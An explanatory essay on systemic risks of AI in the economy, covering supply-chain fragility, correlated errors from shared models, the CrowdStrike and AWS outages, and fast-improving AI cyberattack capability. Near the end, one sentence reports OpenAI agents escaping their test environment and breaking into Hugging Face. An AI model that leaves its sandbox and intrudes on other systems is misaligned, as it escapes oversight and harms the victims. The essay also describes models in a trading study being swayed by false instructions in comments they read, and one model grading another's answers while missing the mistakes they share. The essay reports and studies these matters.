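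Collapse can take time, as in Martin and colleagues' model. In the appendix, Elliott and colleagues describe failures that spread in rounds, as firms run out of parts and then stop supplying their own customers. In the two-input example, suppose x falls from 0.85 to 0.84 in a very deep chain. The share of firms able to produce falls from 86% to 81% after ten rounds, 72% after thirty and below 1% by the fiftieth. Output recovers if x returns to 0.85 while more than about 71% of firms can still produce. Below that share, restoring the links to their old reliability is not enough. The length of a round depends on how long firms can continue without a delivery, so the same collapse could take days in one industry and years in another.

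### Why firms stop at the edge

Firms can make their links more reliable by visiting suppliers, questioning odd instructions or keeping a second supplier ready. In Elliott and colleagues' model, each firm chooses how much to spend on this and earns nothing if it cannot produce.

The two-input example shows why firms spend too little on their links. Suppose every firm in a very deep chain has links with x = 0.85. If one firm saves money by letting its own links slip to 0.84, its chance of being able to produce falls from 86.3% to 85.5%, which may be worth the saving. But if all firms do the same, almost none of them can produce. Similarly, a firm that alone improves its links to 0.86 raises its chance to 87.2%, but if all firms did so, everyone's chance would rise to 90.2%.

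A planner choosing x for the whole economy would never stop near the threshold. Just above it, a tiny improvement in links produces a very large gain in output at a modest cost, so the planner would keep investing. If the product is not worth that expense, the planner spends almost nothing on it. Elliott and colleagues prove that whenever production takes place, firms left to themselves invest less than a planner would. As with stock, this is because a firm ignores much of the benefit to everyone further down the chain.

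In the model, nobody produces when output is worth little compared with the cost of reliable links. When output is worth much more, firms invest enough to stay clear of the threshold. Across a whole range in between, they end up almost exactly at the threshold, which underinvestment alone would not cause.

To see why, suppose output becomes somewhat more valuable within that middle range. Firms start to strengthen their links, and because they are at the threshold, even a slight improvement lets many more firms produce. The added competition lowers each firm's profits. Suppliers have also become more dependable, so a firm gains less from improving its own links. Both effects discourage further investment. Output ends up higher, but x is still at the threshold. Elliott and colleagues proved this result for products with at least three inputs, and their numerical work suggests it also holds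 for two.

Even firms that expect a shock may stay at the threshold for abrupt failure, because no single firm can make the network safe. If a small subsidy is offered for reliable links, firms cut their own spending by about as much as the subsidy adds. More firms can then produce in normal times, but the network remains just as exposed to shocks. Only a large and lasting subsidy moves it away from the threshold.

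These results depend on firms being too small to influence the network. A company the size of Toyota or Airbus bears a large share of the losses when its suppliers fail, and it can inspect them, lend to them or pay for spare capacity. It may therefore behave somewhat like the planner within its own chain. The model probably fits better where many small firms supply one another and no single buyer can see or pay for the whole chain.

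### One weak product

Real products differ in how many inputs they need and how many firms can supply them. Elliott and colleagues extend their model to include these differences, and call a product critical if firms can make it now but could not if every supply link weakened even slightly. They show that every product that depends on a critical product, directly or through other inputs, is also critical.

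One worked example has seven products. Four of them are inputs for one another. The other three also need one another, and each needs one of the first four. At the outset, between 93% and 99% of the firms making the first four products can produce, compared with just over half of those making the other three. Weakening every link slightly barely affects the first four products but ends production of the other three. The first four could not collapse while the other three survived, because each of the three needs an input from the four. But real suppliers also depend on their customers for sales, so a collapse among customers could damage them too.

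An industry's collapse can harm other industries even if they do not depend on it for made-to-order parts. The ordinary goods it sold become scarcer and more expensive, which may push other industries to the threshold of collapse. Elliott and colleagues simulated this with 100 sectors. When 12 were fragile at the start, 13 eventually failed. With 24 fragile sectors, 50 failed, and with 26, all 100 did. The remaining sectors were also closer to the threshold in the last case, so the two extra fragile sectors do not explain the whole increase from 50 failures to 100.

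### Which way AI would push

The model does not include AI, so its implications for an AI-run economy are inferences. AI could change the number of inputs, the number of suppliers and the reliability of links, and some of these changes would make supply chains more fragile while others would make them less so. The table gives the threshold for very deep chains, calculated from the same formula.

| Inputs per product | Suppliers per input | Lowest link reliability that sustains production |
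|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.904 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.647 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.731 |

AI is likely to add inputs. A factory that plans its work with AI needs an AI model, computing capacity and a steady supply of data. Each counts as an extra input in the supply-chain model only if the factory cannot quickly replace it. A system that a vendor has spent months fitting to the factory's machines would count, but a standard service that many companies sell would not. If a firm that previously needed two inputs came to need such a system as a third, links that work 85% of the time would no longer be reliable enough.

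The effect on the length of chains is harder to predict. Cheaper coordination might encourage firms to outsource work they once did themselves, which adds stages, while better design tools might let them bring some of it back. Extra stages can reduce output even without a sudden collapse. *Critical demand in a stochastic model of flows in supply networks* (Feld and Barthelemy, 2025) simulates firms whose capacity varies at random between 0 and 1. Without inventory, a chain of N firms can meet a steady demand of at most 1/(N + 1), which is a half for one firm and a tenth for nine. When firms hold some inventory, the loss is smaller, and a short chain with many direct suppliers can meet more demand than a long line of the same number of firms.

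More suppliers would help a great deal. In the table, adding a third supplier for each input more than offsets the effect of needing a third input. For made-to-order parts, however, the firm must agree on a design with each new supplier, so finding suppliers quickly is not enough.

AI could also make each link more reliable by catching mistaken orders, comparing specifications and tracking shipments. If the improvement is large, firms should move far from the threshold. A moderate improvement, like a small subsidy, could raise output in ordinary times without adding protection against a general shock.

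Firms may also use more reliable supply links to make more complex products. Elliott and colleagues suggest that small improvements in commercial institutions, such as courts that enforce contracts, can make complex production worthwhile where only simple production was possible before. If AI has a similar effect, firms will use some of the gain in reliability to make products with more inputs, which need more reliable links.

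The most hopeful possibility is that AI makes fewer inputs made-to-order. Software that can adapt a design to the available parts and find suppliers that can produce today would bring firms closer to buying on an open market. Elliott and colleagues show that the abrupt collapse disappears in such a market, because firms order only from suppliers that can produce. In the two-input example with x = 0.70, 83% of firms could then produce regardless of the number of production stages, compared with only 19% after five stages of made-to-order production. This benefit, like that of fast switching, depends on the working suppliers having spare capacity.

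All of these calculations assume that links fail independently, which becomes less realistic as more firms use the same AI system to place and check orders. A faulty update might make each firm's links only slightly less reliable, so that no single firm notices much difference. But it would reach all of them at once, and a network already close to collapse cannot withstand a small, widespread drop in reliability.

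## Shared AI models and correlated mistakes

When many firms rely on the same or similar AI models, their errors tend to coincide. Researchers call this reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop and can lose the whole harvest to one disease.

### Why errors stop cancelling out

Suppose 100 shops forecast next week's demand for batteries, and each forecast is typically 10 boxes too high or too low. If the errors are independent, shops that order too much largely offset shops that order too little, and their combined order is typically wrong by about 100 boxes (10 × √100). If every shop makes the same error, the combined order is wrong by 1,000 boxes.

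Most real cases lie somewhere in between. The correlation ρ measures how closely two shops' errors move together, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they move in step. If each of N forecasts has an error with variance σ² (the square of its typical size), the variance of the average error is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The sum of the N errors has variance Nσ² from the errors individually, plus N(N − 1)ρσ² because they are correlated. Averaging divides the sum by N and its variance by N², which gives ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls ρσ² a floor, because adding forecasters shrinks only the second term.

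With 100 shops and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average error is 0.307σ², about the same as with three independent forecasts. The combined order is typically wrong by about 550 boxes, compared with 100 if the errors were independent, even though no shop's forecast has got worse.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
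|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A shared model can make up for the correlation only if it is much more accurate. For the battery supplier to do as well as it would with independent forecasts, each shop's typical error must fall from 10 boxes to 1.8. A shop that cares only about its own shelves would switch to the shared model even if that cut its error only to 9.

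### How a better model can leave both firms worse off

In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that firms can all choose a more accurate shared algorithm and all do worse as a result. Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since reviewed the wider case against monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). The paper describes the original model, in which two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same pool of candidates. Each firm uses either its own algorithm or a better public one.

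A hypothetical case shows how this can go wrong. Two firms are hiring from the same three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's own test ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and last otherwise, independently of the other firm's test. A vendor offers both firms a test that ranks that candidate first 80% of the time and last otherwise. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

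| | Rival uses its own test | Rival uses the shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own test | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the shared test | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the shared test whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 42% if both had kept their own tests. The chance is lower because the second firm, using the same test, repeats the first firm's mistake, when a separate test might have found the candidate whom the first one missed.

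The loss occurs only if the shared test is right between 75% and 84% of the time. Both firms would gain from using a more accurate test, and a firm whose rival used a less accurate one would keep its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under their assumptions, there is always some level of accuracy at which a shared algorithm causes a loss, however good the firms' own algorithms are. The loss is usually modest, as it is here. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work showing that firms free to choose their algorithms achieve at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, and often much more.

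### How often models make the same mistakes

These examples assume that separate models make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of that assumption. It compared more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, using their existing answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The answers came from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349, each with more than 12,000 questions. The comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

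When both models were wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the second, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

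More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. This may be partly because strong models get most easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on hard questions, where one wrong answer may be especially plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The reason for a shared error makes little difference to a firm's customers, but it matters to a firm choosing a second model, because another vendor's model may be just as likely to get the same question wrong.

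Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one AI to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. A firm that uses one model to approve another's purchase orders may therefore catch fewer errors than the approving model's accuracy suggests.

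Running a supply chain is more like forecasting than like answering exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. At face value, this makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

The models are probably less alike than that number suggests. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. If two models independently give forecasts near 50%, both errors will be close to −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so the errors will correlate strongly. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common tendency.

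*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that failures were less similar among programs written by stronger models than among those written by weaker ones. On a scale where zero means independent failures, the least similar pair of models scored 0.80 and the most similar pair of weak models scored 2.40. The paper suggests that stronger models avoid simple errors that weaker ones share. Better models therefore do not make more similar mistakes in every kind of work.

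Even the least similar pair failed together more often than it would have if failures were independent. This limits the benefit of having several models write the same program and taking a majority vote. If three programs each failed independently on 1% of inputs, at least two would fail together on about 0.03%. Research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) found that combining different models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

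### What a second vendor adds

Ross and colleagues doubt that a bank or retailer worried about shared errors would gain much by buying models from different companies. They had seven models respond to 64 trading scenarios, which varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the price gap, then compared the models on the behaviour that the gap did not explain.

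Among the 21 pairs of models, those with higher average scores on general tests of ability behaved more alike. Whether both models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company. They also estimate that averaging any number of these models would leave about half the variance of a single model, so a large group would reduce variance about as much as two independent models would.

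However, the evidence about vendors is thin. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four vendors, so any seven include only three pairs from the same vendor. A substantial vendor effect could easily go undetected in so few pairs. The strongest model on the list was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is far less capable than the best systems of late 2026. The unexplained behaviour also isn't always a mistake, since two models may both sensibly trade less when prices are volatile.

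Kim and colleagues compared far more pairs of models and did find a company effect. After they adjusted for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. These effects are small compared with the average agreement of 42% and 60%. Using a second vendor probably reduces shared errors, but most of them remain.

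Ross and colleagues give one mathematical reason for this. They divide a model's unexplained behaviour into a part it shares with its own family of models, a part it shares with all models because they face the same circumstances, and a part unique to it. Using several families averages out the first part but not the second.

Suppose the model family accounts for 30% of the variance, shared circumstances for 30% and each model's own quirks for 40%. A very large group of firms using one family is then equivalent to 1.7 independent deciders. Spreading the firms evenly over two families raises this to 2.2, and over five families to 2.8. No number of families can raise it above 3.3. The second family adds almost as much as the next three together, and after that only better or more varied information would help much.

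Models from different vendors can also have a common origin. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, which is much cheaper than training from scratch. The smaller model can learn the larger one's mistakes along with its skills, because wrong answers are not marked in the training examples. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that models from several developers shared more weaknesses after training on one large model's outputs. A firm that buys models from three vendors may therefore be buying three imitations of the same larger model.

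Models trained on the same data can also share blind spots. Suppose one delivery in a thousand involves a flooded road. A set of 1,000 past deliveries has a 37% chance of containing no floods, and every model trained on it may then make the same mistake when a road floods. With 5,000 deliveries, the chance falls to 0.7%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a mathematical study of this problem, shows that retraining on the same data with different random settings helps when the first error came from chance in the training process, but not when the data lack the necessary examples.

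A buyer who can't rely on vendor names to find an independent second model needs another way to choose one. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for one in how models write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a file-compression program to compare the answers from each pair of models. Compressing two texts together saves more space than compressing them separately if the texts contain similar patterns. To remove similarities that came only from using the same characters, they repeated the comparison after shuffling each text.

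Tieman and Markou then gave the models questions from ten unrelated tests, five times each, and counted how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer mistakes. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared mistakes was −0.216 after they controlled for the models' ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten tests, but clearly different from zero on only four. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared mistakes.

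A correlation of −0.216 is too weak for a firm to predict whether two particular models will fail together, but the difference between the most and least similar pairs is large enough to be useful. On a scale where zero means no more shared failure than chance, the average was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. The correction for chance accounts for tempting wrong answers, but it doesn't fully separate shared weaknesses from questions that are hard for every model. A buyer could use the method to draw up a shortlist, then test the models together on its own work.

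### The same information and the same choices

Different models can also fail together because they receive the same information. Ross and colleagues tested the effect of shared information in a simulated market for a single asset. The asset's true value began at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random.

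When the models received an accurate but noisy estimate of the true value, their agreement helped. The more models there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average gap between the two was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

In another version, every trader also read eight comments each round falsely claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The average gap between price and value then grew to between five and seven times its size in a market of only random traders. With neutral comments, every order had moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, only 68% of orders did so for the Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku and 42% for Claude Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

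The test was severe because the false comments were unanimous and told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily a model follows instructions in what it reads. Each market also used copies of only one model. Mixing models might have reduced the damage, because some resisted the comments better than others, but all three performed much worse. Adding a second model also gives little protection against a false weather report or price feed if both models rely on it.

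Similar models can also make the same choice when no one has made a mistake. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models simple open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. Some had an incentive to match a partner's answer, and others to give a different one. When the aim was to match, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When the aim was to differ, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

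Many of the models wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but they often chose the same obscure answer. This makes the rush to a single replacement supplier more likely. If ten suppliers are equally good, two firms that choose at random will pick the same one 10% of the time. Two copies of a language model may do so much more often, even if both are told to pick a supplier that others won't.

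Random choice is an easy remedy. Ballestero and colleagues found that the models differed more from one another when they wrote a long list of possible answers and then chose one at random. A purchasing system could use ordinary software to pick a supplier at random from a list of acceptable ones. Similarity may matter less in more complex tasks than naming a city. Ballestero and colleagues cite a study by Imas and colleagues (2025), which found no evidence that AI bargaining produced more uniform outcomes than human bargaining.

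### The case for sharing a model

Decisions made by different people aren't fully independent either. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. A fair assessment would compare AI's shared errors with those of the people or older software it replaces. In many trades, nobody has measured how closely those errors correlate.

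A more accurate shared model can also reduce joint failures. Suppose several vendors' models each make the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and in 2% of cases they are all wrong together. If every firm switches to a single better model that is wrong 1% of the time, each firm's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of cases in which all firms are wrong together falls from 2% to 1%. The more often the vendors' models already make the same mistakes, the less protection firms lose by giving up diversity and all using the best one.

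In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, accuracy mattered more than diversity. Firms hired the best candidates when each used one of the latest models, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Apart from a baseline in which firms chose candidates blindly, they did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. The result is better evidence for using good models than for sharing a single model, because the firms with the latest models used models from five companies.

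Many critics of monoculture worry most about people whom every employer's algorithm rejects. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% received no interview, whereas almost everyone would have received one if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

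Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whichever algorithms firms use. When one firm rejects a candidate in favor of someone else, another may well hire that candidate. This is a good answer for hiring, but it is weaker where the total isn't fixed. A bank can refuse every applicant below a certain score, and an automated purchasing system can refuse every order from a region it classifies as risky. If all banks or all purchasing systems make the same error, none will accept the business the others refused.

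A shared system can also combine many sources of information. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. Firms that all used the average of many independent estimates did best, followed closely by firms that each used a separate estimate. Firms that shared a single estimate did worst. In principle, a vendor could keep the benefits of diversity by averaging independent estimates within one product, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure how practical this would be. The vendor would have to pay for all the separate data and models, and every customer would still depend on the same product.

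These comparisons all measure average decision quality, which makes sense for hiring. But a shared model, like the shared warehouse controller, could make better decisions on average and still be the wrong choice where simultaneous failures do the most harm.

Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture is that it may stop people from learning. If a supplier's first few deliveries happened to be late, a single purchasing system used by everyone might drop the supplier, and nobody would find out that it was usually punctual. In their simulations, people chose repeatedly between two options and always took the one that had done better so far. They were more likely to misjudge which option was better when they shared one record of results than when separate groups kept their own. A shared system could deliberately try uncertain suppliers from time to time, but each customer would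 prefer that someone else took the risk.

People can also prevent an AI's errors from spreading by not following its advice. Spiro looked for AI influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the AI models' estimates, but the actual outcomes explained most of that movement, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

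The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, which gave them little reason to copy an AI. Spiro found some evidence that the forecasters' biases across subjects already resembled the models' before ChatGPT existed, though the comparison covered only five subjects. Perhaps this is because the models learned from human writing. A busy purchasing manager might follow an AI forecast more readily than these forecasters did, and if software turns the forecast directly into an order, no one has the chance to disagree with it.

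## Software dependence and attacks at machine speed

Automatic updates, like automatic orders, give people little chance to object. A computer installs whatever its supplier sends, and the supplier may send the same file to millions of computers at once, so it can spread a mistake as quickly as it can correct a flaw. Widely shared software also helps attackers, because one flaw can give them a way into thousands of organisations.

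### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, a Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Microsoft attributed the broad damage to CrowdStrike's popularity with firms that run critical services.

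The mistake dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule that could compare 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because the early rules accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never read it. When a rule in the July update required a specific value there, Falcon tried to read a 21st item that did not exist. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

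Several checks missed the problem. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the automated tests also accepted any value in the 21st place, and that the validator for new rules was designed to expect all 21 items from Falcon. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the July rules partly because it trusted this validator and partly because four earlier rules had worked. Falcon's AI models played no part in the crash.

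CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it skipped these stages for detection rules so that it could keep up with new attacks. The faulty update therefore went to every Windows computer that was online with a recent version of Falcon, until CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes.

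Withdrawing the update did not fix the computers that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that technicians had to repair each one by hand unless they could automate the work. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows that more than 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online after nearly six days, and about 99% after nearly eleven.

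Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, about $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages. Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion and the six airlines about $860 million. The 130 manufacturers, which have the highest revenue of any sector, lost only $36 million.

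Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers, yet the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance worldwide. The harm a supplier's failure could do therefore depends less on its share of all computers than on whether hospitals, banks and airlines all use it.

### The Amazon Web Services outage

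Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of October 19, 2025, its database DynamoDB became unreachable in northern Virginia because its entry in the internet's address directory was empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the automation that kept the directory up to date.

One program regularly wrote a new plan for directing traffic to DynamoDB. Three copies of a second program, each in a separate location, applied the latest plan, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. That night, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was up to date, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's entry, a faster copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy replaced the new plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use,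 which emptied the entry.

The deletion also left all three copies unable to install another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Perrow's warning that backups can interact in unexpected ways fits this case well, since a single copy would have had no other copy's work to overwrite.

Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the entry after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Other AWS services depended on DynamoDB, and its return caused new problems.

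While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its registration of many of them. When the database came back, the system tried to register them all again, but there were so many that requests expired before it could finish them. Each expired request went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which had registered every server by 5:28 a.m.

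New virtual machines then started before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks wrongly marked working equipment as broken and took it out of service, which left some customers with too little capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic removal. The outage had begun as a common-cause failure for DynamoDB's users and become a cascade inside AWS. At each stage, people ended the problem by repairing, restraining or overriding the automation. Afterwards, AWS took the automation behind the original fault out of use worldwide until it could fix it.

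The outage disrupted services including Snapchat, Coinbase and the payment app Venmo. The risk analysts CyberCube estimated that it affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in all, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. CyberCube's early estimate of insured losses was rough, ranging from $38 million to $581 million. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) puts the total cost to American companies at $500 million to $650 million.

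That is about a tenth of Parametrix's estimate for CrowdStrike, even though the AWS estimate covers more companies and AWS took twice as long to correct the original fault. Easier repair probably explains much of the difference. Most AWS customers could wait for AWS to recover, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their own machines. Servers already running in Virginia stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies.

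According to Actuarial Review, a mistaken configuration change the following week caused widespread problems at Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a network that delivers websites and applications. An AI model provider could fail in the same way. If thousands of firms used one provider's model to place orders, an outage would stop all of them from ordering, and the backlog of orders could overwhelm the service when it came back. Firms still use AI mainly for office work, so an outage today would probably delay few deliveries, but outages would do more harm as AI agents take over operating decisions.

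### The race to patch

The damage from an attack on shared software depends on how many systems have the exploited flaw and how long they stay exposed. When a supplier publishes a patch for the flaw, it also alerts attackers, who then try to exploit the flaw before customers install the patch.

Suppose 100,000 firms use a program with the same security flaw, and each week half of those still exposed install the patch. If attackers need four weeks to learn how to exploit the flaw, 6,250 firms are still exposed when the attacks begin. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up patching, the development of attacks, or both.

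| Time attackers need | Time for half the remaining firms to patch | Firms exposed when attacks begin |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 7 days | 6,250 |
| 1 day | 7 days | 90,600 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50,000 |
| 1 day | 6 hours | 6,250 |

The number of exposed firms depends only on the ratio between the two times. If both sides become 28 times faster, as in the last row, as many firms are exposed as before, but for less time. The shorter exposure helps against criminals who need days to break into each firm, but not against software that can attack all of them within minutes.

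No patch exists for a flaw that only the attacker knows about. OpenAI (2026) says its GPT-6 Astra model can find previously unknown flaws when it has the right tools and access. AI may also increase the number of systems with the same flaw. Programs written by different models tend to fail on the same inputs, so firms that share no code could still have similar weaknesses.

### How fast AI attackers are improving

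The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack simulated company networks without human help. Attacking one of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

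AISI then built harder networks. In December 2026 it published results for Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
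|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, released a few months earlier.

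A separate set of shorter tasks shows the trend better. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models had improved faster still. The firm Lyptus Research used a similar method with a 50% success rate and found that the length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

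These estimates become unreliable for the strongest models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the newer models in the May report completed almost all of them. The earlier trend is more reliable, because leaving out any single earlier model kept the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The simulated networks were also easier to attack than a well-defended company. In the Zero Energy tests, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against helping with attacks, and no person or AI was watching for intruders. One important Windows protection was switched off for technical reasons. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a mistake in the network's router let the models skip some of the outer defences. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most large organisations rely on heavily.

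Other features of the tests may have understated the models' abilities. AISI used a fairly simple setup, and says more computing power, better tools or a human guide could have improved the results. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. He also warned that the tests do not show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about unmonitored networks than about those with alert defenders.

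AI models also improved greatly in tests on real software. The security firm Irregular had models attack current commercial products without planting any flaws in them. The success rate on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on medium tasks from 15% to 30%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

Attacks involving AI are already happening. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that separate AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department in late 2026. Engadget wrote that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack. These brief accounts do not establish how much of the work AI did. Attacks can also happen without anyone ordering them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their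 test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) counts as a fully autonomous intrusion.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and they have some advantages. A software company can give an AI its complete source code, have it attack a copy of the product as often as needed, and send one patch to every customer. AISI reported in May that defenders had made significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. But it has no measure of those gains to compare with its tests of attackers, so nobody can yet say with much confidence which side is improving faster.

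The tests suggest defenders could afford to look for weaknesses regularly. At $168 a run, a firm could have an AI attack a copy of its network every week for less than $9,000 a year. Engineers would still have to build the copy and fix whatever the AI found, which would probably cost far more.

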